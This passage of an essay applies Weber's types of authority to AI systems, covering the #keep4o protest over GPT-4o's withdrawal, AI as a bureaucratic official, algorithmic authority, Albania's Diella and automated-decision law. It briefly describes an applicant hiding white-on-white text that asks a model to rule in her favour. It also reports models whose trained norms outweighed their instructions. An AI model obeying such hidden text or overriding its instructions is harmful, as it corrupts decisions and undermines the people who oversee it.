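These figures are provisional. Wu had checked only the classification of reasons, using 200 posts, five models and one human coder. None of the categories covers instructions from the model, so the analysis could have missed a few cases of obedience. Still, a movement of disciples would probably have talked about the leader's orders, and the most common demands were about how a company should treat its customers. The users were disputing OpenAI's right to make the decision alone. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were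 nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). A clear loss of choice did not make the language of friendship and grief significantly more common.

The model could still have prompted the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, and Lopez credits GPT-4o with inspiring the campaign. If so, the model had great influence. But people who defend a companion because it has made them fond of it are acting on that fondness, just as people persuaded by a program are acting on its arguments.

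Disciples would also defend a prophet without waiting for his orders, so the protest alone cannot rule out charisma. Better evidence comes from how people described the model while they had it. The posts that Lai quotes praise it for warmth, comfort and creative help, and none describes a command. One user complained that GPT-5 was "even daring to make demands", which is what Weber's prophet does. OpenAI had also made GPT-4o write its eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. Wu notes that the eulogy became part of the controversy instead of settling it. Followers who took the model's word as binding might have accepted its farewell, though they could also have thought that OpenAI had forced it.

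On this evidence the protesters were attached to GPT-4o and did not obey it.

### When the leader is withdrawn

Charismatic authority exists in its pure form only at its beginning. To last, it has to become traditional, rule-bound or a mixture of both, a change Weber called routinization. Followers want the community to continue, and the staff want this even more, because they want families, secure positions and a reliable income. These interests become most visible when the leader disappears and someone has to succeed him.

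Weber listed six ways of settling the succession. The third column of the table extends his list to a withdrawn AI model.

| Weber's solution | His example | Counterpart for an AI model | What people then follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for someone who shows known signs of the gift | The search for a new Dalai Lama | Users look for the old persona's traits in other models | The list of signs, which becomes a tradition |
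| Use an oracle, lots or another technique | The war oracle that is said to have chosen Saul | A public contest picks the model | The method of selection |
| The leader names a successor | Early Roman magistrates | The old model endorses a new one | The act of naming |
| The staff identify the successor and the community agrees | Clergy or nobles crown a king | The most devoted users declare which model has the gift | At first the gift, later the correct procedure |
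| Kin inherit the gift | Hereditary monarchy | The next version takes over because it belongs to the same family of models | A position in the line of descent |
| A ritual transfers the gift | The consecration of priests | A company installs each new model under the same product name | The office, whoever or whatever fills it |

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 most resembled the last two solutions, because the product was still called ChatGPT and a newer member of the same family answered the questions. The protesters did not accept GPT-5 as the heir. They called GPT-4o's successors "cold," "robotic," and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", as Lai recounts. Weber would have expected some resistance of this kind, because personal claims on a leader's charisma fade slowly.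 For example, Christian martyrs and ascetics once absolved sins through their personal charisma, and it took time for absolution to become a power of the bishop's or priest's office.

When an AI system is withdrawn, what survives depends on whom or what people were devoted to. Lai cites research by Jaime Banks on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users who thought their companion could move tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. The users in Lopez's survey who carried a persona from one model to another also thought it could move, so for them it could outlive the model. GPT-4o's defenders more often thought their companion could not exist without that model. Lai found few accounts of moving elsewhere, and only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

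A model also differs from a dead prophet because its owner can bring it back, as OpenAI did in August 2025, or alter it while it is in use. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Users could therefore temporarily lose the companion they thought they were talking to, without any formal succession.

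Devotion to GPT-4o did not turn into a lasting order during the period Wu studied. Posts peaked around the final retirement and then gradually declined. The strongest of Weber's motives for creating a lasting order may also have been missing, since the protesters had no positions in the model's service to protect. One of Lai's users called the loss a blow to their creative business, but the business used the model as a partner and did not exist to spread its teaching.

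If people accepted each new model simply because it was the current one, they would be trusting a position instead of following an exceptional individual. The model's authority would then be shifting from charismatic to traditional or legal.

### The charisma of founders and of promises

People who seem devoted to an AI may instead be devoted to someone or something else. The charisma may belong to the founders of AI companies, whom admirers credit with exceptional vision. A popular leader could also lend an AI his charisma by appointing it to a post. Or the charisma may lie in what the technology promises. Morgan Ames, who studied the One Laptop per Child project, calls a technology charismatic when it wins devotion for what it promises to do, largely regardless of what it achieves. RAND describes a similar mood in Silicon Valley, where people have long entertained the idea that AI might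 lead to something like religion. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for instance, has spoken of "the arrival of an alien intelligence".

The promise of future AI can inspire people to invest money, change careers or put up with failures, but it cannot issue commands. People who make these sacrifices are following an ideal, or the human leaders who speak for it.

These interpretations predict different behaviour when a model is replaced. People devoted to a founder should accept the new model because he recommends it, and should follow him if he moves to another company. People attracted by the promise of AI should welcome the newest model as a step towards it. Only people devoted to a particular model should resist a more capable successor, as the #keep4o protesters did. In posts that Lai quotes, one told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "This feels cruel, Sam", and another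 wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter". These users, at least, were attached to the model. They were a small, self-selected group, and the many people who switched to GPT-5 without protest may have believed in the promise of AI, trusted the company or just wanted a working tool.

People's reactions to a model being replaced show what they are attached to, but it takes conflicting instructions to show whom they obey. Suppose Digital Deepak told its users to fast for three days and Chopra publicly disowned the instruction. Users who then stopped fasting would have been following Chopra. Users who continued because the program had called on them to fast, even though they were hungry and wanted to stop, would be treating the program itself as a charismatic leader.

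## Rational-legal authority: obedience to rules and offices

An official needs only a valid rule that creates a post and a proper appointment to it. The rule can be new, unlike the customs that support a traditional chief, and the official doesn't need the exceptional gifts of a charismatic leader. Legal authority therefore seems to be the type that an AI could most easily hold, although Weber assumed that people would fill the posts. He described the official as a salaried employee with a career, and a program fits some parts of that description better than any clerk and other parts hardly at all.

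### What people believe when they obey the law

Weber thought that legal authority depends on people accepting five connected ideas:

- A group can make any norm into law, by agreement or by imposition, because the norm is useful or because it expresses a rational value.
- The law is a consistent system of abstract rules, and administrators apply them to particular cases.
- Whoever gives commands occupies an office and must follow the same impersonal order.
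- Whoever obeys does so only as a member of the group, for instance as a citizen, and obeys only the law.
- Members owe obedience only within the limits that the order sets for the office.

Take again the imaginary by-law that lets an AI system decide parking cases and issue fines. The first idea is what makes the by-law possible, because a council that can enact any norm can enact one about software. It doesn't have to pretend that the ancestors used software too. The remaining ideas limit the system. It could fine a driver for overstaying but not for littering, and the by-law would bind it as much as it binds drivers. (Whether real statutes and courts allow such a post is a separate question.)

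An office also needs a sphere of competence, which for Weber has three parts: a set of duties, the authority to perform them, and clearly defined means of compulsion with conditions on their use. A general-purpose language model has no such sphere, since the same model can decide a fine, draft a speech and answer a medical question. Weber's remarks on the papacy suggest a solution. He interpreted papal infallibility as a universal competence that operates only when the pope speaks *ex cathedra*, in his official capacity. A city could likewise treat the model's decisions as official only when the model issues them through the city's case system, and not when it writes them in a chat window.

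Legal authority lets people appeal to a higher office, so a human tribunal could hear appeals against parking fines issued by an AI system. Weber noted that hierarchies differ in whether the higher office corrects a decision itself or leaves the correction to the lower office. If the tribunal sends cases back, the system needs a way to take in the correction, or it may issue the same fine again.

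### The ten criteria for officials

Legal authority is purest when a bureaucratic staff exercises it. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarize the ideal type as a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound, impersonal, meritocratic and disciplined body of public servants. Weber gave ten criteria for its officials. The table applies them to the parking system, assuming the city hires it from a software company.

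| Weber's criterion | The parking system | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are personally free, and subject to authority only in their official duties | It has no private life outside its duties, and its owner controls all of it | Poor |
| They belong to a clear hierarchy of offices | The city can place it under a tribunal | Good |
| Each office has a legally defined sphere of competence | The by-law can define one, if the city also makes the software keep to it | Good |
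| They take the office by free contract | The city and the company sign a contract to which the system is not a party | Poor |
| Superiors appoint them for technical qualifications, ideally after an examination | The city can test it on thousands of old cases before using it | Good |
| They receive a fixed salary, usually with a pension, and may resign | The company receives the fee, and the system cannot resign | Poor |
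| The office is their sole or main occupation | This copy does nothing else, but the same model works for many other customers | Mixed |
| The office is a career with promotion | A newer version replaces it | Poor |
| They do not own the means of administration or their own position | It owns nothing, but it is itself a means of administration, and the company owns it | Mixed |
| They work under strict discipline and control | Its operators can inspect, change or stop it, but cannot rely on its fearing any penalty | Mixed |

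Technical qualification is the system's strongest point, although a high examination score is weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person. A model that passes a law examination may not recognize that a photograph shows a car on a tow truck, which a person who passes the same examination can usually do. *Bureaucracy* (2019), a reprint of another of Weber's texts, adds that a fully developed office demands the official's full working capacity. Weber was contrasting this with earlier times, when officials did public business on the side. A model can serve a hundred cities without neglecting any of them, so the reason for this criterion largely disappears.

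Two further marks of bureaucracy, written records and impersonality, seem to favour software. An official must record decisions, rules and even preliminary proposals in writing. A program can log every step, but only if someone builds it to do so. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) points out that digital systems do not necessarily produce the records needed for accountability or prevent people from altering them afterwards.

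Weber's ideal official works *sine ira et studio*, without hatred or passion, and therefore treats everyone in the same situation alike. The parking system cannot favor relatives or act on a grudge. Weber presented impersonality and equal treatment as parts of one spirit, but software can be impersonal without treating people equally. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, cite a study of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The study found that COMPAS systematically overestimated the risk for African-American defendants.

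The criteria that an AI fails have practical purposes, and its owner can achieve some of them by other means. Promotion gives superiors a way to control officials, and Weber thought that elected officials were harder to discipline because their prospects did not depend on a superior's judgment. An owner who can rewrite a model doesn't need to offer it a promotion. A fixed salary separates an official's income from the business of the office. An AI has no use for a bribe, but if the company that owns it earns a commission on every fine, the company has the kind of private stake in the office that salaries were supposed to remove.

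An AI also does not have to meet all ten criteria to hold legal authority. The criteria describe the staff of the purest type, and Weber recognized that some people with legal authority fall outside it. Presidents and ministers, for example, need no technical qualifications, and he called them officials only in a formal sense. Obedience depends on the five ideas. A driver can believe that the by-law obliges her to pay even though the system receives no pension. The system's lack of freedom, a contract and the right to resign matters more to the question of who controls it.

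### Whose official is it?

Weber considered free contract essential to modern bureaucracy because it lets the employer choose among candidates. He used the term *patrimonial bureaucracy* for cases where slaves or other dependants fill the offices but work in a formally bureaucratic manner. A company's AI system fits this description well because it can apply a by-law, keep files and answer to a tribunal, but cannot leave.

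The comparison is imperfect because a patrimonial ruler staffed his administration with his own dependants, whereas a city that uses an AI model relies on someone else's. A closer parallel is the proprietor who ran a mercenary army as a business, whom Weber listed among the pioneers of modern bureaucracy. A prince could hire such an army and choose its enemies, but the soldiers owed their positions to the proprietor.

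The parking system is also subject to both a city and a company. In law it is the city's official, because the city created the post and drivers pay because the by-law requires it. But the company that supplies the software may have more control over what the system does. Suppose the city tells the system to cancel fines for drivers who were taking someone to hospital, but the company's next update happens to make the model less likely to accept excuses, and cancellations fall by half. The by-law has not changed and drivers still think they are obeying the city, but the company has in effect changed the city's rule.

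Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that because private companies developed all the leading models, the more these models shape new rules, the more legislative power shifts to private hands. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, observes that model providers already set guardrails and written "constitutions" that affect what people around the world can say and find, without the usual public authorization. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a supplier might also go bankrupt or lose interest in the product, and that a system a government depends on can become a means of blackmail.

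A city could avoid much of this by running its own copy of the model and deciding when to change it. The system would then depend on the city, as a royal slave depended on the king. But ownership would not be enough if nobody at city hall understood the software. Weber thought that people who are not technical specialists have only very limited control over a bureaucratic machine.

An AI's lack of tenure causes a separate problem. Weber observed that judges have rights to their posts so that they can apply norms independently. An AI has no such protection, since its owner can replace it after an unwelcome ruling. It might be reliable in cases between the city and an ordinary driver, but there would be reason to doubt it in a case about the software company's own delivery vans.

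A human official may also owe his post to a patron, and Rudolph and Rudolph (2011) criticize Weber for overlooking how far patrimonial features persist in bureaucracies. A hired AI's dependence is complete, however, and is written into a contract that the public can ask to see.

### Applying rules or imitating the results

A conventional program applies rules that anyone who reads code can check. A program that issues parking fines, for example, might contain a line that sets a fine of 60 euros for overstaying by more than ten minutes. A model trained on parking wardens' past decisions contains no such line. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs resemble those decisions. If the model then agrees with the wardens in 98 cases out of 100, it may have learned the ten-minute rule, or it may have learned something that usually goes with overstaying,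 such as parking near the station.

Testing a model on more old cases of the same kind would not show whether it applies the rule or reproduces old patterns. Testers would have to change one thing at a time. If they move the car to another street but keep the times the same, the fine should not change. If the council extends the grace period to fifteen minutes, fines for twelve-minute overstays should stop at once. An official who applies the rule passes both tests, but a model that reproduces old patterns may fail them.

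Engel describes an experiment that resembles the second test. He and two colleagues gave four language models dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, and instructed them to follow a strict ethics of duty, to judge by consequences, or to balance the two. Google's Gemini was quite responsive to the instructions, and Mistral's model responded somewhat. Meta's Llama hardly changed its answers, and Anthropic's Claude was difficult to shift toward judging by consequences. These dilemmas are very different from routine administrative rules such as parking by-laws, and newer versions of the models may behave differently. But an official is supposed to apply the legislator's norms, and in this experiment the norms that some models had acquired in training outweighed their instructions.

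A model can also react to things that no rule makes relevant. In Engel's example, an applicant writes an instruction in white letters on a white background, asking the model to decide in her favour. The human supervisor sees a blank margin, but the model reads the text and may comply. A clerk who granted an application for that reason would be breaking the rules, even if his other decisions were sensible.

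Human officials are opaque too. Engel accepts that the workings of the brain are at least as obscure as those of a language model, but adds that people have thousands of years of experience dealing with other people. They have a fair idea of when a tired clerk will make mistakes, but no comparable sense of when a model will.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that overseers don't need an explanation of how an AI system works, because they can check from its inputs and outputs whether it is doing its job. For example, if an AI marks where two documents disagree, someone can read both and see whether it is right. They think such checks will always be feasible in a bureaucracy as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. The argument is convincing when there is a correct answer to compare with, but weaker for questions such as whether a driver had a reasonable excuse.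 Competent wardens disagree about that, so a checker can only say whether the model's answer is within the range of answers wardens usually give.

Weber's standard was fairly modest, since he did not expect rules to settle every case. He writes in *Bureaucracy* that the management of an office follows general rules that are "more or less stable, more or less exhaustive" and that officials can learn. When a driver appeals a fine, the tribunal asks whether the facts and the by-law support it, not what the warden was thinking. By this standard, an opaque model applies a rule to the extent that its decisions keep following the rule when the facts or the rule change. If its results are right only while new cases resemble old ones, it is imitating the results of rule-following. The same model may apply some rules and imitate the results of following others.

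Opacity might still stop people from believing in a system that passes every test. Abiri calls it a legitimacy defect, whether it comes from a model's complexity or a company's trade secrets. People who get no reasons they can understand will find even a correct decision arbitrary. He relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them.

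Yet belief in legality does not require much understanding. Many taxpayers could not calculate their own bill, but they assume that someone at the tax office could and that a higher office would correct a mistake. Consistent with this, Abiri suggests published principles, short letters giving reasons in plain language, and a review of decisions people object to, but does not demand that every output be open to detailed analysis. An official who can explain and reverse the system's decisions may therefore strengthen belief in its legality more than a technical account of the model would.

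A system that optimizes is harder to reconcile with legal authority than one that is merely opaque. Mökander and Schroeder distinguish between using AI to automate routine decisions and using it to search for the policy that best achieves a goal. They imagine a state that uses AI to optimize its taxes to reduce economic inequality. A similar system for parking, with the goal of keeping the streets clear, might fine one driver 140 euros because her record suggests that 60 would not deter her. The fine would serve the by-law's purpose, but she could not ask whether the system had applied the rule correctly, because no rule would have set her fine.

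Weber noticed a similar tendency among human officials, who like to treat their work as a means to the public's welfare. He expected them to pursue that aim by enacting regulations and then applying them formally. An optimizing system could also work through regulations if it only proposed new scales of fines and the council voted on them. Mökander and Schroeder see an advantage in this use of AI because it forces governments to state their goals openly.

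### An official or part of the machinery

Schmitz and Bryson reject the idea of an AI official altogether. In a democracy, they argue, a bureaucracy is legitimate because responsibility for each decision runs through a chain of people to elected representatives. The chain works only if everyone in it responds to rewards and penalties. People do, because they continue to care about keeping their jobs, status and freedom. A designer can make an AI system respond to incentives too, but an operator can just as easily remove that response or delete the system's memory of being penalized, so nobody can depend on holding it to account.

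If an organization treats such a system as responsible anyway, it creates what they call an "ethics sink", a gap in responsibility that people overlook because they have blamed something that cannot be held responsible. Suppose the parking system fines an ambulance crew during an emergency, and the city explains that the system made the decision. This sounds like an adequate answer, even though no one has taken responsibility for the fine.

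They conclude that an AI should have the same standing as a bureaucracy's procedures, forms and filing systems. These greatly affect what officials can do, but nobody thinks of punishing them. They compare AI systems to the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of the organization, while people decide where it goes. Humans must therefore answer for every decision an AI affects and be able to check that the AI works correctly. The organization should not use AI where it would damage the faithful execution of the law or the long-term stability of government. The humans must also have real discretion. Otherwise they become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a machine they could not control.

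The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed instead that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, and that people can sanction it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this is no more a punishment than swatting a fly.

Weber's judges are a more awkward case for Schmitz and Bryson. The law deliberately shields judges from penalties for their rulings, yet no one concludes that judges are equipment. Schmitz and Bryson could reasonably answer that a judge can still lose office for serious misconduct and would care about losing it. But that answer implies that an official needs only some exposure to penalties, possibly quite remote, rather than constant discipline.

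Their argument is about who ought to be responsible, not whom or what people would actually obey. They report evidence that people attribute moral status to AI systems, including in public services, and they regard this as a danger. The public could make the mistake they describe and obey an AI as if it were an official. Their argument gives governments a reason to prevent this and a way to do it. If every parking notice named the human office responsible for it, most drivers would probably regard the system as the traffic department's equipment.

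### Is obedience to computation a fourth type?

Some writers think that people defer to computation itself, not only to the rules that authorize it, and that this deserves its own category. In 2009 the internet writer Clay Shirky used the phrase "algorithmic authority" for the decision to treat the output of an unmanaged process as authoritative even though no human vouches for it. His example was Google's ranking of web pages. *Algorithmic Authority* (Lustig, 2022) extends the phrase to algorithms that direct what people do, such as the software that distributes small paid tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

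Lustig's main case is Bitcoin, a digital currency without a central bank. Users' computers check each payment against a public ledger to prevent anyone from spending the same money twice. She found through interviews and a survey that users preferred the algorithm's authority to that of conventional institutions, which they considered untrustworthy.

In *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, Torkestani and Mansouri (2025) propose adding two types to Weber's list because they think his types do not capture the opacity of computation. *Rational-technical authority* draws its legitimacy from statistical optimization and claims to objectivity. *Agentic-technical authority* belongs to AI agents that plan and pursue goals partly on their own, which shifts accountability to a combination of humans and machines. The first type is familiar from cases such as loan refusals, where a person who accepts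 the decision "because the computer worked it out" is probably deferring to the calculation rather than to any statute.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people paraphrase Weber. Lustig concludes that algorithms draw mostly on rational-legal authority, but she adopts a definition of it as an "appeal to efficiency, and the rational fit between means and intended goals". Engel similarly explains Weber's rational source of legitimacy as the idea that legitimate government solves real social problems. Weber himself wrote of belief in legality. A parking algorithm that clears the streets gains legitimacy on the first two readings, but on Weber's it has no legal authority until a valid rule grants it some, however well it works.

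Efficiency explains why rulers want a bureaucracy, but not why anyone feels bound to obey one. Readers can confuse the two because Weber also praised bureaucracy as the most efficient form of administration and traced its superiority to technical knowledge. Abiri makes the same distinction with social media companies, which made publishing and organizing far easier while the public increasingly questioned their right to set the rules.

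In a laboratory experiment by Engel and two colleagues, participants paid 30% of their earnings as a tax that went to charities and similar organizations, and they could buy more influence over the choice of recipient. They paid for influence and were more honest taxpayers when they had it. Their expectations about the other participants suggested, though, that they valued influence chiefly as a way of getting the money to recipients they approved of. This is evidence that people support arrangements that produce results they like, which is different from a duty to obey when the results are unwelcome.

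Torkestani and Mansouri's evidence for a new type of authority also mostly concerns things other than authority. They compare the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo with the way online platforms remove posts and suspend accounts. The platform has power over a user whose post it removes, but she has not obeyed anyone. It also has power over a user who avoids a topic to protect her advertising income, but she is acting out of self-interest. They also cite survey figures from 30 European countries in which 54% of respondents relied on AI-filtered feeds but only 28% had high trust in the systems behind them. People can rely on a feed without believing that it has a right to command.

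A better case for a separate category comes from an old criticism of Weber. In his introduction to Weber's book, Parsons objected that Weber had merged technical competence with the legal powers of an office. A physician in private practice gives "orders", and patients mostly follow them because they believe she knows more than they do and will use her knowledge to help them. She has a degree and a licence but no power to compel anyone. The treasurer of a company can sign cheques for large sums because the rules empower him to, not because he is better at signing cheques than a bank clerk. The sociologist Peter Blau later took up the same objection.

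On this view, much deference to AI is the kind patients show to physicians. Someone who takes a program's advice about her diet believes in its competence, and if she ignores the advice she may feel foolish but has not disobeyed anyone. Whether this counts as authority depends partly on how the word is defined. Parsons called it authority, but Weber's definition of obedience requires a formal obligation that the patient doesn't have. Either way, the category is much older than computers, and a program that gives good advice would belong to it.

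The sociologist Roberta Satow suggested a different gap. She proposed a missing type, value-rational authority, which rests on belief in an absolute value, and applied it mainly to professional organizations. A version for computation is imaginable. A person might hold that decisions ought to be objective, whatever the consequences, and feel obliged to accept a calculation because it comes closer to that ideal than any human judge. Such a person would be following a principle and treating the program as its interpreter. This is the most plausible form a fourth type could take, because it includes a sense of duty that mere reliance lacks. But Satow derived the type from Weber's own categories, and people could as easily attach the ideal of objectivity to a human scientist.

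These possibilities predict different behaviour once no rule authorizes the system's output. Suppose the council repeals the parking by-law and makes sure drivers know, but the system keeps sending notices and nobody collects unpaid fines. Drivers who stop paying were obeying the law. Those who pay because they think the system has good judgment about what they owe the neighbourhood are treating it as an expert. Others may think the fine is too high and know that nothing will happen if they ignore it, but still pay because the system calculated it. They may be obeying the system itself, or they may only be acting from habit, so it would be worth asking them again a few months later.

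Bitcoin comes fairly close to a real test of a fourth type of authority, because its algorithm needs no government to authorize it. But Weber's legal authority also covers associations whose members establish rules by agreement, and the people Lustig studied knew the code well, discussed it constantly and often thought about how to improve it. She also found that they combined the algorithm's authority with human judgment rather than trusting it blindly. A user who accepts a loss recorded in the ledger, because those are the rules she joined under, is acting like a club member who pays a fine under the club's rules. A fourth type would require someone who had joined nothing and expected no benefit but still felt bound by the algorithm's result.

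## Whether the law lets an AI hold an office

A legislature that wants an AI system to issue parking fines can give the system one of three legal positions. It can make the system an AI office-holder, such as the city's parking adjudicator, with powers of its own. It can leave the post to a person, such as the head of the traffic department, and provide that every fine from the system counts as hers, whether or not she has seen it. Lawyers call this rule a deeming provision and the fine a deemed decision. Or the legislature can treat the system as a tool whose suggestions have no legal effect until an officer adopts them.

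These arrangements differ in practice when the official is absent. If the head of the department spends a month in hospital, deemed decisions continue to bind drivers in her name, while a tool's suggestions remain unsigned. An AI office-holder could make decisions without her, but the legislature would have to settle who pays when the AI fines the wrong driver.

Belief in legality is a belief about what the rules provide, so a statute can influence it but cannot dictate it. For example, a driver who learns that the by-law treats the system as a tool has a reason to stop thinking of it as an official.

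### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Albania made the best-known attempt to put an AI in high office. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's public services portal. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100 per cent free of corruption", according to The New Daily's *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (2025). Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes a later interview in which Rama argued that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, which he thought valuable in a "country of cousins". Weber's official has much the same advantage, because he works without hatred or passion.

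President Bajram Begaj never appointed Diella to any post. His decree of 12 September named Rama prime minister, and its second article made Rama responsible for the creation and functioning of the virtual minister. When journalists asked whether this violated the constitution, Begaj stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, the Denver Gazette reported. A second decree, on 15 September, appointed the cabinet, and the human ministers swore an oath with a hand on the constitution. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* notes that Diella was not among the ministers listed. The Albanian Government's page on the new cabinet mentions the virtual ministry only as one of Rama's responsibilities.

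Diella's appearance in parliament that month followed the same legal form. Rama gave it the floor during his own speaking time, citing the decree that had made Diella part of his responsibilities (Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*). The avatar's speech included the claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). That may be literally true, but the constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, and only citizens are eligible. Opposition members shouted and banged their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

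#### The constitutional challenge

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the two passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. The Court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

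Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* sets out those reasons. The Court considered three powers under which it might have heard the case, and decided that none applied:

- It can review general rules, but these passages concerned one person, the prime minister, and created no new powers or structures.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the members of parliament had not shown that anyone had encroached on a power of their own.
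- It can examine whether an office-holder is eligible, but nothing in the decrees had made Diella a member of the cabinet or any other constitutional official.

The Court described Diella as an AI platform, a tool for processing procurement data that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. According to the passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to a program. Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organization, property or legal responsibility of its own.

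So the opposition lost partly because the Court did not regard Diella as a minister. The Court found only that it had no jurisdiction, and ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the ruling did not declare the arrangement constitutional. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the passages down. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the Court should have stopped after its first reason, warning that ruling on questions nobody had raised could prevent people from bringing them to the Court later.

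The Court's general remarks will probably matter more than the result. It said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Responsibility stays with the body or official that the law gives the power to, and officials cannot use the technology as an excuse. If an AI's results may affect people's rights, its use needs a clear and predictable legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system. Albania had little of this a year earlier. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil-society organizations, found that the existing instruments gave technical guidance but imposed no clear legal duties.

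According to the Court, Diella is a tool. Rama is accountable for setting it up and running it, and the competent official is accountable for each tender.

#### The agency and the actress

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors acted against eight people in a case about the agency's tenders, including its director and deputy director, who were both placed under house arrest (Tirana Times, 2025). Prosecutors suspect the two of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. By August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets but had not indicted anyone, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relies on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. In November the former director still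 had to report to prosecutors, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, and the accusations remained unproven.

Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The case still bears on Rama's argument, because the people a program depends on might take bribes even if the program cannot. Erjon Curraj, an expert interviewed by OCCRP, said the main question is who controls the system's data and guarantees its integrity (24 Ore's *OCCRP*).

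The actress Anila Bisha, who lent Diella her face and voice, has sued the Council of Ministers, Rama, AKSHI and a private company for €1 million in damages. She says that her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant. According to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*, the contract expired on 31 December 2025, and a government spokeswoman called the suit absurd. In early 2026 an administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the main case to proceed. Bisha also told Reuters that people now call her Diella and think she is a government minister. If so, some Albanians believe that Bisha holds a ministerial office that the Constitutional Court could not find in the decrees.

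#### What Diella has decided

Diella has so far helped with paperwork. In a video message of November 2026, the avatar claimed to have had more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and to have helped issue over 160,000 electronically sealed documents. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* adds that a new version can take requests in ordinary language, open the right service and prepare the document. A citizen who gets a certificate this way receives a service without obeying anyone.

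Diella's work on tenders has hardly begun. The Albanian Government (2025) explained that Diella would prevent officials from writing a tender's terms to suit a favoured company, as happened when an old tunnel tender required experience with musical systems, and would make bidders' documents public. A year after the announcement, its role in tenders was still unclear and it had no staff or budget, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

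Rama's own description has also become more modest. At the United Nations in September 2026 he spoke of an AI "instrument" (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). In November he announced a second system, Gjoni, for procurement, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying it would not be "closed off on Diella's screen". If a losing bidder can demand a manual check, people run the procedure, and the AI has a smaller role than a minister who awards every contract.

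### Automated decisions in Germany and Australia

Ordinary administrative law has gone further than Albania did. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (the latitude courts leave an authority in judging certain matters). For example, a law could let software charge every driver who overstays a parking limit by more than ten minutes a fixed 60 euros, but the software could not have discretion to waive the charge. German tax law similarly lets tax offices assess taxes automatically unless something in a case calls for an official's attention.

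This does not make a machine an official. The same statute defines an administrative act as a measure taken by an authority, so the notice legally counts as a decision of the tax office or the city. It is therefore a deemed decision in substance, although the law attributes it to an institution rather than a named person.

In Australia, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the department head's control, and deems each decision to be the department head's own. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 does the same for the immigration minister. Neither section has a general exclusion for discretionary decisions, as German law does, so programs can make a wider range of decisions without a person considering them.

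*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a provision. Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, received a letter in a deputy commissioner's name that quoted a lump sum of about A$839,000 and described it as including the interest. He paid it, but the tax office later demanded more interest, explaining that nobody had decided to waive it. An officer had entered details into a system that generated the letter from a template, and had not checked the text.

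The Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, and that the letter was only the outward act. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that it would be unfair if an agency could disown what looked to the recipient like its decision.

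On the majority's view, software has no mental process that the court would recognize, so a program's output is at most a tool's suggestion unless a statute provides otherwise. Kerr's objection is strongest from the recipient's side, because Pintarich believed that an official entitled to set the sum had set it, and he could not have learned otherwise from the letter.

### The European rule on solely automated decisions

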